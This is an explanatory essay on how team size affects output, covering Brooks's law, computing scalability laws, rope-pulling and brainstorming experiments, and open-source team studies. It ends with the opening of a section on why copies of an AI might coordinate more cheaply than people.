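Routine work allows wider spans, because subordinates run into fewer problems that need a manager and fewer that involve their colleagues. Terrazas's figures for 2024 support this only when part-time staff are included. Hotels, restaurants and entertainment had 11.9 non-managers per manager, and information and professional services had 4.3, but many restaurant staff work part-time. When Terrazas counted only full-time staff, the professional firms had slightly more people per manager. Headcount is a poor measure here, because two people who each work half a week may need no more of a manager's time than one who works full-time.

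A manager can direct more people if the workers are better trained, because they send fewer problems up, and if the manager is more skilled, because each problem takes less time. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite a study of US law firms in which more knowledgeable managers led larger teams. Gallup reports that managers become less engaged in their work as their span grows, and argues that people with a natural talent for managing can manage larger teams. Gallup sells assessments of such talent, so it has a commercial interest in the second claim, though it is hard to dispute that managers differ in ability.

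Technology can widen or narrow the span. If software helps workers find answers themselves, they pass fewer problems up and the span widens. Cheaper communication shortens each request for help but also encourages people to ask more often. If the expert who supports 32 workers spends ten minutes on each call instead of fifteen, but every worker asks twice a day instead of once, the span falls to 24. If workers still ask twice a day but each call lasts five minutes, it rises to 48. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, which uses data on firms in the United States and seven European countries, found evidence that the two kinds of technology differ in this way. Tools such as computer-aided design were associated with more independent workers and wider spans, while data networks were associated with less independence for both workers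 and plant managers.

The best arrangement for a single company can change within a few years. Ewens and Giroud found that drug companies added layers after the Covid-19 pandemic raised demand for their products, as Garicano's model predicts when more work makes it worthwhile to add specialists. Companies that adopted AI removed layers, which also fits the model if the technology made it easier for workers to find out what they would once have had to ask a manager.

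## Why can adding people to a late software project delay it further?

*The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) states a well-known rule of software management: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." New people have to learn a project before they can be of much use, and only the people already doing the work can teach them. Close to a deadline, teaching can take more of the experienced members' time than the newcomers' work makes up for.

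Frederick Brooks took charge of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's new family of computers, in 1964. At the peak, over a thousand people worked on it, including writers, clerks and machine operators, and IBM put about 5,000 person-years into it between 1963 and 1966. The system came out late, used more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and did not perform well until several releases later.

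Brooks blamed much of such trouble on the man-month, the unit managers used for planning. A job's cost is the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but planning a schedule the same way means assuming that ten people can do in one month what one person does in ten. Brooks thought this assumption held for picking cotton but was not even approximately true of writing an operating system.

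### What extra people cost

The most obvious delay comes from training the newcomers. Each has to learn the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work, so the training effort grows in proportion to their number. In a 1974 extract from *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks reports two estimates from other managers of big projects. One thought that a large project could grow by 30 per cent a year, and that faster growth strained the informal contacts that hold it together. The other expected a fifth of the staff to leave every year. At that rate, a project with fifty people has to train ten a year just to stay the same size.

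Somebody also has to divide the work again. When a job split among three people is split among five instead, people hand over half-finished pieces, some completed work is wasted, and the team has more connections between the pieces to test at the end.

More people also means more pairs of people who may need to talk. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can pair up with *n* − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Suppose, as an invented figure, that every pair needs half an hour a week out of a 40-hour week:

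| People | Pairs | Hours each person spends talking | Hours left for other work, whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 117 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 190 |
| 10 | 45 | 4.5 | 355 |
| 40 | 780 | 19.5 | 820 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 24.5 | 775 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 29.5 | 630 |

Beyond about forty people, this team gets less done with every person it adds. But the formula does little to explain why a small project slips. Going from three people to five more than triples the number of pairs, yet adds only one hour to each person's weekly coordination. A team of fifty also has 1,225 pairs from the first day, whether or not it is late. Brooks said the number of pairs matters only if each part of the task needs separate coordination with every other part, a condition that people who quote the formula tend to leave out. Like Graicunas's count of a manager's relationships, the number of pairs is a count of possible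 conversations.

Some figures from IBM suggest that conversations between programmers greatly reduce how much they write. Joel Aron, a manager there, studied nine large systems and found that a programmer wrote about 10,000 instructions a year on systems that required very little interaction, 5,000 on those that required some and 1,500 on those that required a lot. The systems with the most interaction may also have been the hardest to write, so we can't attribute the whole difference to talking.

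Finally, some work cannot be split. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. He thought debugging was often similar, because its steps have to follow one another. He recommended scheduling a third of a software project's time for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. Many of the projects he examined were on schedule until system testing, when the programmers run all the parts together. So managers often find out that a project is late when the remaining work is hardest to share.

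Of these costs, ramp-up is largely a human one, while work that cannot be split would hold up any kind of worker.

### Two more programmers

Brooks described an invented project in which three programmers plan to finish a job of 12 person-months in four months, with a milestone at the end of each month. They reach the first milestone a month late. If the manager believes they misjudged only that first stage, she has two months left for 9 person-months of work. That requires four and a half people, so she hires two more.

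One of the three veterans spends the third month training them, which leaves two people to do the planned work. At the end of that month, 7 person-months of work remain, and the five trained team members finish it in another 1.4 months, or 4.4 months after the project began. The original three would have needed five months, so if training were the only delay caused by hiring, the manager would have been right to hire.

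Brooks gets a worse result because he also counts re-dividing the work and the extra testing, though he puts no number on either. He says that "substantially more" than 7 person-months of work would remain, and that the product would be just as late as if the manager had added nobody. For that to be exactly true, the extra work has to come to 3 person-months, a third of what was left when the new people joined. Even then, the project finishes no later than it would have without them, so his example shows two people's work being wasted but doesn't quite show that adding people makes a late project later.

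How early the newcomers arrive makes a great difference. The Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks’ law* (2014) reduces the question to one condition for hiring to pay off:

Time left after training > effort lost to training ÷ newcomers' output per month

In Brooks's example, training two newcomers takes a month and uses up one person-month of the old team's time. The newcomers then contribute two person-months every month, so they make up the loss half a month after their training ends. To avoid delaying the project, they must therefore arrive at least a month and a half before the old team would have finished without them. If re-dividing the work and testing take another 3 person-months, the newcomers need two months after training to make up the loss, so they must arrive at least three months before that date.

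| Months the original three still need | With two newcomers, counting training only | With two newcomers and 3 person-months of extra work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

With a month to go, hiring makes the project later even on the kinder assumption. With six months to go, it helps on both.

The last row shows a second version of Brooks's story, in which the team underestimated the whole job by half. Now 18 person-months remain, and a manager who insists on the old deadline wants nine people, so she adds six to the original three. Brooks left the calculation "as an exercise for the reader" but had no doubt that the larger team would deliver a poorer product, and deliver it later, than the original three would have.

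Brooks's exercise does not clearly support his claim. Suppose all three veterans do nothing but teach for a month. Nine trained people then share 18 person-months of work and finish in two more months, for a total of three, while the original team would need six. To take longer than six months, the larger team would have to create more than 27 person-months of extra work, over twice the original estimate for the entire job. Brooks's point about tasks that cannot be split would have been a better argument. If the remaining work has only four or five independent parts, some of the nine will have nothing useful to do.

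### Is it true?

Brooks introduced his law with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously", and it applies only to projects that are already late. It does not cover adding people to a year-long project in its second month.

McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, objected that nobody can tell whether new people delayed a project without knowing when it would have finished without them. In a typical case he describes, a team plans to take twelve months and at month nine believes it is three quarters done. At month eleven the manager adds two people and moves the date to month fourteen. The team releases the product at month sixteen, with parts missing, and the developers blame the new people. But month fourteen was a guess, and McConnell cites a survey in which the average business system overran its schedule by 120 per cent. At that rate, the project might have finished in month twenty-six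 without the new people.

He argues that managers therefore turn down help when it would still be useful. A team that thinks it will finish in three weeks won't hire anyone, then regrets it six months later when the project is still unfinished. The table above supports his argument, because the more a team underestimates the time left, the longer newcomers have to make up for the time spent training them.

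McConnell also thought Brooks had exaggerated the training time. He doubted that three people could do enough work in two months for a newcomer to need a whole month to learn it. That doubt is fair for Brooks's example but less so for OS/360, where each programmer had a copy of a project workbook of more than 10,000 pages. Like Brooks, McConnell offered no measurements of training time, and fifteen years later The Shape of Code could find none for software projects. McConnell did agree that every project reaches a point after which adding people does harm. He and Brooks disagree about how late that point comes, which depends largely on how long training takes.

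Researchers have tried to make up for the missing data with simulations. Abdel-Hamid (1989), in *The dynamics of software project staffing*, simulated a real project and tested how far its manager could have traded staff against time. The model was based on interviews with managers at five organizations and on published findings. According to *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, which extends the model, its new employees do half as much as experienced ones, who lose time training them. In a 1991 book about the model, Abdel-Hamid and his colleague Stuart Madnick concluded that adding people to a late project always raises its cost but does not always delay it further. The new people set the project back immediately, and it takes weeks to recover, so adding them early is much safer.

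A smaller simulation came out closer to Brooks. Caulfield, Kohli and Maj (2004), in *Sociology in Software Engineering*, simulated eight developers on a project that should have taken about a year but took two. They objected to the assumption that all developers must talk to each other, so in their model most coordinate with only some of the others. When the manager decided in month eight to hire four more developers, the project finished only marginally sooner, and hiring eight saved just one further month. This result is hard to interpret. The model slows newcomers while they learn but leaves out the time others lose teaching them, which matters most in Brooks's example. Without that loss, and with more than a year of work left, adding four developers to the original eight ought to have saved several months. Caulfield and colleagues say only that some constraining force seems to be at work.

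At least one real project is a clear exception. It had fallen behind schedule halfway through, but its managers doubled the staff and met the original date. An engineer named Stutzke, who built a simpler model of the time and effort needed to absorb new staff, tested the model on this project.

Data on large numbers of software projects are held mainly by companies that sell estimates. Project Times' *Adding Manpower to a Late Software Project Makes it Later*, written by two employees of one such company, QSM, uses its records. Among large business systems, those built by exceptionally big teams took roughly as long as other systems of the same size and had more defects. They cost about three times the average for a system of 50,000 lines of code, and almost eight times the average for one of a million lines. The article says that adding people does make a late project later, but a few lines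 on it concedes that this is hard to tell. That uncertainty is reasonable, because the records show which projects had big teams but not which ones hired people after falling behind. Managers may also give the biggest teams to the projects already in the most trouble. But if large teams do cause even part of the extra cost, that spending saves very little time.

### The shortest possible schedule

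In *A theorem of software engineering* (2019), the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer promotes a limit on how much faster a project can go if it has more people from the start. He finds this limit far better supported than Brooks's law. Whatever the budget, spending more can shorten a project's nominal schedule, the one that standard estimation methods give as the best, by no more than 25 per cent. A project with a nominal schedule of twelve months can therefore finish in nine months, but not in eight.

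The figure goes back to Barry Boehm, who published a study of 63 software projects, most of them in aerospace, in 1981. His formula for the best schedule is:

Months = 2.5 × (person-months)<sup>1/3</sup>

A job of 1,000 person-months should take 25 months with an average of forty people. Because the time needed grows with the cube root of the effort, a job eight times as large takes only twice as long if the team is four times as big. Boehm found that hardly any projects succeeded in less than three quarters of the time the formula gives, however many people worked on them.

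"Hardly any" is weaker than Meyer's "firm limit", which he compares to a universal constant. McConnell's 2006 book on estimation, Meyer's main source, plots curves from several studies. Meyer says they differ on the maximum reduction in time, though none puts it above 25 per cent. OS/360 seems to break the limit. Its 5,000 person-years are 60,000 person-months, for which the formula gives about eight years, or six with the maximum reduction, and IBM spent about four. The comparison is rough, because the formula uses the effort a job ought to need, while IBM's total includes any wasted effort. OS/360 was also a collection of programs, including several compilers, that separate teams could work on at the same time.

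Meyer presents the theorem as a replacement for Brooks's law, but the two answer different questions. Knowing that a project staffed well from the beginning can reach its shortest schedule doesn't tell the manager what to do in month eleven. In an earlier piece for Communications of the ACM, Meyer also objects that the law only describes bad management, because "the good manager is the one to whom Brooks' Law does not apply". Stated that way, his objection can't be disproved, since any manager whose new hires made things worse would be counted as a bad one. He is more convincing when he says that a good manager changes how people communicate as the team grows.

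### Giving people less to tell one another

Brooks first considered using fewer people, but he saw that this would be too slow. He calculated that ten programmers would still have needed ten years to build OS/360, even if each was seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer and having so little to communicate made the team another seven times as productive.

He preferred a proposal by Harlan Mills, another programmer, to organize software teams like surgical teams. At most two of a team's ten people design the program. One person, the surgeon, designs and writes it, and discusses it with a copilot. The other eight support them and include an editor for the documentation, a tester, someone who builds tools and a clerk who keeps the records.

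This removes most of the pairs. If 200 programmers all have to consult one another, there are 19,900 pairs. Suppose they instead form twenty surgical teams of ten, where only the surgeons deal with other teams and everyone else deals with one person in their own team. Then there are 190 pairs of surgeons and nine links inside each team, or 370 in all. However, each surgeon has to understand everything the team produces, and a surgeon's mistake has wide effects.

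For this to work, the program must be divisible into parts that twenty surgeons can design more or less separately. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). His examples include a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to even out. One can predict a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes without considering the other rooms. Over a day, the other rooms affect it, but only their average temperatures matter. Similarly, programmers working on one part of a nearly decomposable program need to know that part in detail and the others only in outline.

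The computer scientist David Parnas proposed a way to build programs like that, which he called information hiding. Programmers divide the program into modules and hide each module's inner workings from the rest of the program, which can use the module only through a fixed set of operations, called its interface. Suppose one module stores customers' addresses. Other programmers need to know how to get an address from it, but not how it stores them, so its programmer can reorganize the storage without telling anyone.

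On OS/360 Brooks had done the opposite and let every programmer see everything, which is why the workbook was so enormous. In 1975 he called Parnas's idea a "recipe for disaster". Brooks (1995), in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, took this back, writing, "Parnas was right, and I was wrong." He still thought that hiding could lead to disasters. A programmer who cannot see the code behind an interface may misunderstand what it does, and the error shows up only when the parts run together.

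A design with clean modules will not last if the teams don't match it. The programmer Melvin Conway observed in 1968 that organizations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. One organization he knew of assigned five people to write one compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine, and three people to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three. Two pieces of software fit together only if the people who made them agreed how they should, so the boundaries within a program tend to follow the boundaries between the people who wrote it. Managers can therefore influence the design by forming teams around the modules they want. This also helps explain why re-dividing a late project is so disruptive, since the program is still divided the way the old teams were.

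Modules can also shorten the ramp-up, since a newcomer has less to learn. When a reader suggested this on The Shape of Code, its author replied that developers have always tried to work this way, and that the documents describing a program soon go out of date. He thinks newcomers spend most of their training learning why things are the way they are and what the team is aiming for, and that this knowledge is spread among the team's members.

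If modules do help, they could change Brooks's example a great deal. Suppose the two newcomers take over a separate module that nobody has started, one veteran can explain it to them in a week, and nothing else has to be re-divided. Training them takes a quarter of a person-month of the veteran's time, which they make up within four days of finishing. Hiring them could then speed up the project with as little as a week and a half left, compared with three months in Brooks's version. But the team would have to have defined that module before the project was late.

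## How does output grow as a human group grows?

Brooks's law is about people who join a project late. A more general question is how much more a group of a hundred will get done than a group of ten when everyone starts together. Computer engineers faced the same question when they began building machines with many processors. Three of their formulas give curves that researchers can compare with measurements of human groups.

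### Three curves from computing

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a task that nobody can share limits how fast any group can finish it. His law uses the parallelizable fraction, *p*, which is the share of a task that several workers can do at once because its parts do not wait for one another. For *N* workers:

Speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

If one worker needs one day for a whole task and a fraction *p* of the work can be shared, *N* workers finish that part in *p*/*N* of a day. The rest still takes 1 − *p* of a day, so the total stays above 1 − *p* however many people join. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which tests this rule, Amdahl's law, on teams of AI agents, gives the limit on the speedup as 20 if 95 per cent of the task is parallelizable, but only 2 if half of it is.

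Most of the gain comes early. With *p* = 0.95, ten workers are 6.9 times as fast as one, and a hundred are 16.8 times as fast. With *p* = 0.5, ten workers are 1.8 times as fast as one, and adding a thousand more raises that only to about 2.

John Gustafson, who worked on a machine with 1,024 processors, replied in 1988 that people who get a bigger computer seldom run the old problem on it. They take on a bigger one. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008) gives his version:

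Speedup = (1 − *p*) + *pN*

Here *p* is the share of the group's own working time spent on parallel work. If a hundred people spend 95 per cent of a day working in parallel, one person would need 95 days to do that part, so the speedup is about 95.

The two laws agree when applied to the same task. In Gustafson's larger task, the part that nobody can share is only about 1/1,900 of the whole, so Amdahl's formula also gives 95. Gustafson's result depends on that part staying the same size while everything else grows. De Prony's tables nearly meet this condition, because the mathematicians' formulas would have worked equally well for twice as many sheets, but a larger operating system also needs more design work.

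Neither formula includes the time people spend keeping one another's work consistent. In 1993 Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, added it in what he called the Universal Scalability Law:

Speedup = *N* ÷ (1 + *a*(*N* − 1) + *bN*(*N* − 1))

*Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) explains the formula's two parameters. The first, *a*, accounts for waiting, as when two processors need the same file and one has to queue. The second, *b*, accounts for making copies of data match again after they diverge. If *b* is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with *a* = 1 − *p*.

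Suppose a job would take one person 1,000 hours, with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.001. Fifty hours of the job cannot be shared, the other 950 can, and each worker loses one hour to every colleague:

| Workers | Unshareable work (h) | Share of the rest (h) | Reconciling (h) | Total (h) | Speedup | Speedup without reconciling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 950 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | 95 | 9 | 154 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
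| 31 | 50 | 30.6 | 30 | 110.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.5 | 99 | 158.5 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 999 | 1,050 | 0.95 | 19.6 |

Output peaks near 31 workers, at about nine times what one worker produces. A hundred workers produce slightly less than ten do, and a thousand produce less than one. Amdahl's curve flattens but never falls, and *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores* (2011) treats the peak as the main difference between the two laws.

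The universal scalability law does not hold for every human group. According to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), it rests on the idea that the work of administering a system grows with the square of the system's size. Brooks assumed the same when he counted pairs. If each of the hundred workers had to reconcile work with only nine colleagues, they would finish in 68.5 hours, a speedup of 14.6, and the curve would have no peak. Researchers also can't look up *a* and *b* for a human group, so they have to measure its output first and then fit the values.

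### Gains from specializing

All three formulas also treat workers as interchangeable, so they leave out how people get better at their work by specializing, as Adam Smith observed in the pin factory. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy asked why people don't specialize more than they do. Smith's answer was that the size of the market limits specialization, since a village cannot keep a full-time porter busy. Becker and Murphy thought market size was seldom the limit in a modern economy. A large city has several of almost every kind of specialist, and they could divide their work further if a shortage of customers were all that stopped them.

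Their answer was coordination cost. In their model, members of a larger team can each concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises output per person. But combining the specialists' work also costs more per person. The team is the best size when adding another member would raise output per person and coordination cost per person by the same amount.

Suppose that specializing lets each person in a team of *n* produce $100 × √*n* a day, but each loses $10 a day to coordination for every colleague. Someone working alone makes $100. In a team of 25, each person produces $500 and loses $240, which leaves $260, more than in a team of any other size. In a team of 100, each is left with only $10. If the loss per colleague halved, the best team size would rise from 25 to 100. It would also rise to 100 if new knowledge doubled the value of specializing, which is why Becker and Murphy expected the division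 of labour to grow along with knowledge.

In this model, the team of 25 produces 65 times as much as one person, so output grows faster than the group until coordination costs become too large. Theory therefore allows almost any curve, and we need measurements to find out which ones occur.

### Pulling ropes and making noise

Maximilien Ringelmann made the oldest measurements, comparing how hard people pulled on a rope alone and in groups. For decades psychologists knew his work only from a brief summary published in German in 1927. Latane, Williams and Harkins still thought he was a German psychologist when they wrote *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979). Kravitz and Martin found the original article and identified him as a French agricultural engineer in *Ringelmann rediscovered* (1986).

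In the familiar version of Ringelmann's results, one person pulled with an average force of 63 kg, three people with 160 kg and eight with 248 kg. People in the group of eight therefore pulled, on average, about half as hard as a person alone. This fall in output per person became known as the Ringelmann effect.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner noticed that the shortfall was proportional to the number of pairs in the group, at between 9 and 10 kg per pair for every group size. This pattern cannot hold for all larger groups, so it is weaker evidence that each pair adds a coordination loss than it first appears. Fifteen people could pull 945 kg separately, but they form 105 pairs, so a loss of 9 kg per pair would leave them exerting no force at all. Ringelmann tested groups of at most eight, so his figures could not show where the pattern fails.

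In *The Ringelmann Effect*, Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) repeated the experiment with 102 male students in groups of six. They built a wooden frame with angled footrests and an electronic gauge, so that nobody slipped or wasted effort holding up the rope. Output per person dropped when a second and a third person joined but hardly changed after that, whereas a loss from coordinating each pair of people would have kept growing.

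They then tested whether people pulled at the wrong moments or pulled less hard. Thirty-six students wore blindfolds and believed up to five others were pulling behind them. The others were the experimenters' helpers, who swayed the rope slightly and made sounds of exertion but did not pull. The students still pulled less hard than when they thought they were alone, even though they had nobody to coordinate with.

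Latane and colleagues called this social loafing and tested for it by having people shout and clap. In their second experiment, students wore headphones that played a recording of six people shouting, so they could not tell whether anyone was shouting with them. The table gives output per person as a percentage of what people produced alone. The figures for imagined shouting partners come from Psychology Notes HQ's *Social Loafing*.

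| People in the group | Rope, Ringelmann | Rope, 1974, real partners | Rope, 1974, imagined partners | Noise, real partners | Shouting, imagined partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | 91 | 90 | 71 | 82 |
| 3 | 85 | 82 | 85 | – | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | 51 | – |
| 6 | – | 78 | 86 | 40 | 74 |
| 8 | 49 | – | – | – | – |

Latane and colleagues thought that reduced effort explained virtually all of the loss in the 1974 rope experiments. That fits the results for groups of two and three, but in groups of six the loss was 22 per cent with real partners and 14 per cent with imagined ones, so about a third of it may have come from poor coordination. Latane and colleagues also saw a weakness in the design, because students who weren't pulling stood and watched. Anyone who pulled alone therefore had the largest audience and may have made a special effort.

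The noise figures for real groups are weaker evidence of slackening than they look. Sounds that are out of step partly cancel, so six equally loud people produce only about 2.4 times (√6) the sound pressure of one, or 41 per cent of a lone person's pressure each. This cancellation alone would produce almost exactly the drop in the table, even if nobody slackened. The headphone experiment avoids this problem because only one person was actually shouting.

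These tasks separate effort from coordination well because they require so little coordination. Everyone does the same thing at the same moment, and the forces add up. Nobody has to divide the task, explain anything, wait for a result or repair a misunderstanding, and nobody can have a better idea than the others. The experiments show that people may try less hard in a group, which is a human limit, but they provide very little evidence about the overhead that Brooks described.

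### Taking turns to think

Brainstorming is closer to office work. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularized it in the 1950s, claimed that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Experimenters tested this by comparing groups whose members talked to each other against "nominal" groups, whose members worked alone. They pooled the lone workers' ideas, counting duplicates once. The pooled lists were usually longer than the lists from the groups that talked.

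Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe studied why brainstorming groups lose productivity in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987). People might loaf because the group shares the credit, or hold back ideas for fear of criticism. The researchers varied whether participants expected individual or group assessment, and whether they expected others to judge their ideas. Neither loafing nor fear of criticism explained much of the loss.

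A third possible explanation was that only one person in a group can speak at a time. To test it, Diehl and Stroebe put the members of a group in separate rooms, where lights showed when another member was talking. Some participants could speak only when nobody else was speaking, and they came up with far fewer ideas than those who could ignore the lights. This was true even when they couldn't hear the others, so the waiting itself reduced the number of ideas. Someone who has to wait may forget an idea, decide it isn't worth saying, or be too busy remembering it to think of another.

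Diehl and Stroebe called this production blocking. It corresponds to the term for waiting in Gunther's formula, with the chance to speak as the shared resource. It happens because people take turns talking, so a group can often avoid it by writing. In 1992 Brent Gallupe and colleagues found that larger groups produced more distinct ideas when members typed them at the same time than when they spoke.

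Listing ideas is still an unusually easy kind of thinking to divide among people, because the ideas don't have to fit together and the group doesn't have to choose one and carry it out. Software developers, by contrast, have to make their contributions work together.

### One set of projects, two answers

Open-source software projects keep a public record of every change and who made it. A programmer saves a set of changes as a commit, and researchers have used millions of commits to compare teams of different sizes. They usually fit a curve in which output is proportional to the number of people raised to some power. With an exponent of 1, doubling the team doubles its output. Growth is sublinear below 1 and superlinear above it. (Economists who model the growth of research use a similar exponent for the number of researchers.)

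Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They compared the number of commits with the number of active people in each five-day window. On average, commits grew as the number of active people raised to a power of about 4/3, so twice as many people made about 2.5 times as many commits.

They suggested two reasons. One commit may prompt others, for example when somebody spots an error in it or uses it to build something new. A larger group is also more likely to include an extraordinarily productive person, and in many projects a few such people do most of the work. This second mechanism can produce superlinear growth even if nobody helps anybody else. For the Apache web server, though, the researchers measured an exponent of 1.5, and by their figures the second mechanism alone would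 give only about 1.1.

The causation could also run the other way. There is more to do just before a release, so more people contribute and each of them does more. Five-day windows with many people would then also have many commits, even if working alongside others made no one more productive.

Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, came to the opposite conclusion from 58 large projects with more than 30,000 developers. They counted changed characters rather than commits, because commits vary enormously in size and developers in big teams tend to save their work in smaller pieces. They defined the team as everyone who had made a commit in the previous 295 days. The exponent was 0.14, so doubling the team raised output by only about 10 per cent.

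That definition of a team lowers the measured output per person in large projects, because someone who corrected one spelling mistake nine months ago still counts as a member, and large projects attract many such people. When Scholtes and colleagues divided output only among those active in a given week, output per person fell by about 22 per cent with each doubling of the team, compared with 45 per cent on their main measure. They also repeated the analysis without people who had made only one commit, and output per person still fell.

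In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette replied that the two studies had looked at different projects. In their own data, the exponent fell to about 1 or less when more than 30 to 50 people were active, and Scholtes and colleagues had chosen only projects with more than 50 developers.

Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested whether the choice of projects alone explained the opposite results by applying each method to the other study's projects. They found that the method mattered more than the projects. The method of Sornette and colleagues still found superlinear growth in 55 of the 58 large projects, and the method of Scholtes and colleagues still found sublinear growth in 130 of the 159 projects that Gut and Goldman could trace from the earlier sample.

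Each method was biased toward the result it produced. The 2014 analysis seems to have averaged only periods in which output clearly changed with the number of people, which left out many in which extra people made little difference. The later analysis included the first months of each project, when a few founders often upload code they wrote earlier and so look enormously productive. After Gut and Goldman corrected both problems and applied both methods to the same projects, the two methods' shares of projects with superlinear growth still differed by 49 percentage points.

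Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, drew a better sample. Most projects on GitHub, the largest site that hosts open-source code, have very small teams, so a random sample contains few large teams. Gote and colleagues divided projects into ten bands by size, from 2 developers to 1,711, and sampled each band separately. They measured the output of the resulting 201 projects in eight ways, including commits, lines of code and code complexity.

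Output per person fell with team size on all eight measures. Doubling a team was associated with a drop of 13 to 21 per cent, or 22 to 30 per cent after controlling for the number of colleagues whose code each person edited and the share of edits made to other people's code. A doubled team still produced about 40 to 70 per cent more in total, compared with 10 per cent more in the earlier study.

Gote and colleagues also showed that in a sample of small projects, output per person can seem to rise with team size, even though it falls among teams whose members edit the code of the same number of colleagues. This happens because developers who edit the code of more colleagues tend to produce more, and among small teams, members of the larger ones edit the code of more colleagues. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

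You can't use even this careful study to predict what a particular team will do. Team size alone explained less than 15 per cent of the variation, and output per person among small teams varied by a factor of about 10,000. Findings can also depend on the software used to extract the data. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated three published studies of software projects with four extraction tools. Two of the conclusions held with every tool, but the third changed depending on the tool.

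### Large and small science teams

Counts of characters or commits don't measure whether the work was good or new. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans tried to measure newness in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), which covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014.

They looked at what later authors cited. If a paper opens a new direction, later authors tend to cite it without the older work it built on. If it develops an existing idea, they tend to cite both. The disruption index is:

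(papers citing only the new work − papers citing both) ÷ (all papers citing the new work, its sources or both)

Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite both it and its sources, and 20 cite only the sources. The index is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4. It ranges from −1 to 1.

Large teams' papers received more citations on average but were less disruptive. As team size rose from one author to fifty, the typical paper's disruptiveness fell by about 70 percentiles. The same scientists tended to produce less disruptive work when they joined larger teams, so differences between people who like working alone and people who don't do not fully explain the pattern.

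Some science needs a large team. Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves by himself, but it took more than a thousand people to build and run the instruments that detected them in 2015. Teams may be large because the problem is already well defined and needs a lot of work, so a lower score on the index would not show that large teams are worse at science. The index also depends on citation habits, and Alexander Petersen and colleagues argued in 2023 that longer reference lists push it down. Still, a large team's greater output may be a different kind of work, and a count of papers or lines would miss that difference.

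### Why the curves differ

Sublinear scaling is common, but these results do not support a law. The effect of doubling a group depends on the task and on what researchers count:

| Group | What researchers counted | Total output after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One person pulling a rope, then two | Force | 1.8 to 1.9 times |
| People active on an open-source project in the same five days | Commits | 2.5 times |
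| Everyone active on a large open-source project in the past 295 days | Characters changed | 1.1 times |
| Teams in 201 open-source projects of all sizes | Eight measures of changes to the code | 1.4 to 1.7 times |

Results for commercial software are also mixed. Gut and Goldman describe an analysis of industry data by Lavazza and colleagues, who in most cases found no statistically clear gain or loss from size. But projects written in Java and Visual Basic showed gains, and those written in PL/I showed losses.

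A more promising explanation is how much the parts of the work depend on one another. Among their largest projects that the curve fitted well, Scholtes and colleagues compared the two where total output rose most and least with team size. Doubling the team went with a rise of about 84 per cent in Specs and a fall of almost half in Zend Framework 2, a toolkit for building websites.

Specs was apparently the catalogue of a service that distributes software packages. Contributors to such a catalogue mostly add entries for their own packages, and one entry seldom affects another. Zend is a toolkit, so its parts have to work together. As its team grew, each developer changed lines written by more of their colleagues. Maillart and Sornette criticize the study but report the same tendency across its projects. In those where productivity fell most steeply, developers' edits overlapped with those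 of more colleagues as the team grew.

Before changing someone else's code, a developer has to find out what it does and why. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) found that developers were significantly less productive when editing code owned by others than when editing their own. This evidence is only correlational, and people may have to work on one another's code because it has gone wrong. But it fits the earlier calculation, in which a hundred workers reached a speedup of 6.3 if each had to reconcile work with everyone, and 14.6 if each had to do so with only nine others.

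Dependence can also change as a group grows. Scholtes and colleagues describe a study by Adams and colleagues that found three stages in open-source projects. Coordination effort was similar for all teams with fewer than ten developers. In larger teams, it grew more slowly than the number of people, probably because these teams had divided the program into modules. Beyond a critical size, it grew faster than the team.

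## Why might copies of an AI coordinate at lower cost than people?

Since 2010, several writers have argued that groups of AI copies would have less coordination overhead than groups of people. Much of the overhead in human groups comes from differences in what people know and want, and people can pass on their knowledge only by talking, writing or showing. Copies of an AI start with the same knowledge, so nobody has to train them one by one. A programmer can also duplicate an AI agent halfway through a job, with everything it has learned about the job.

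### The argument from copying

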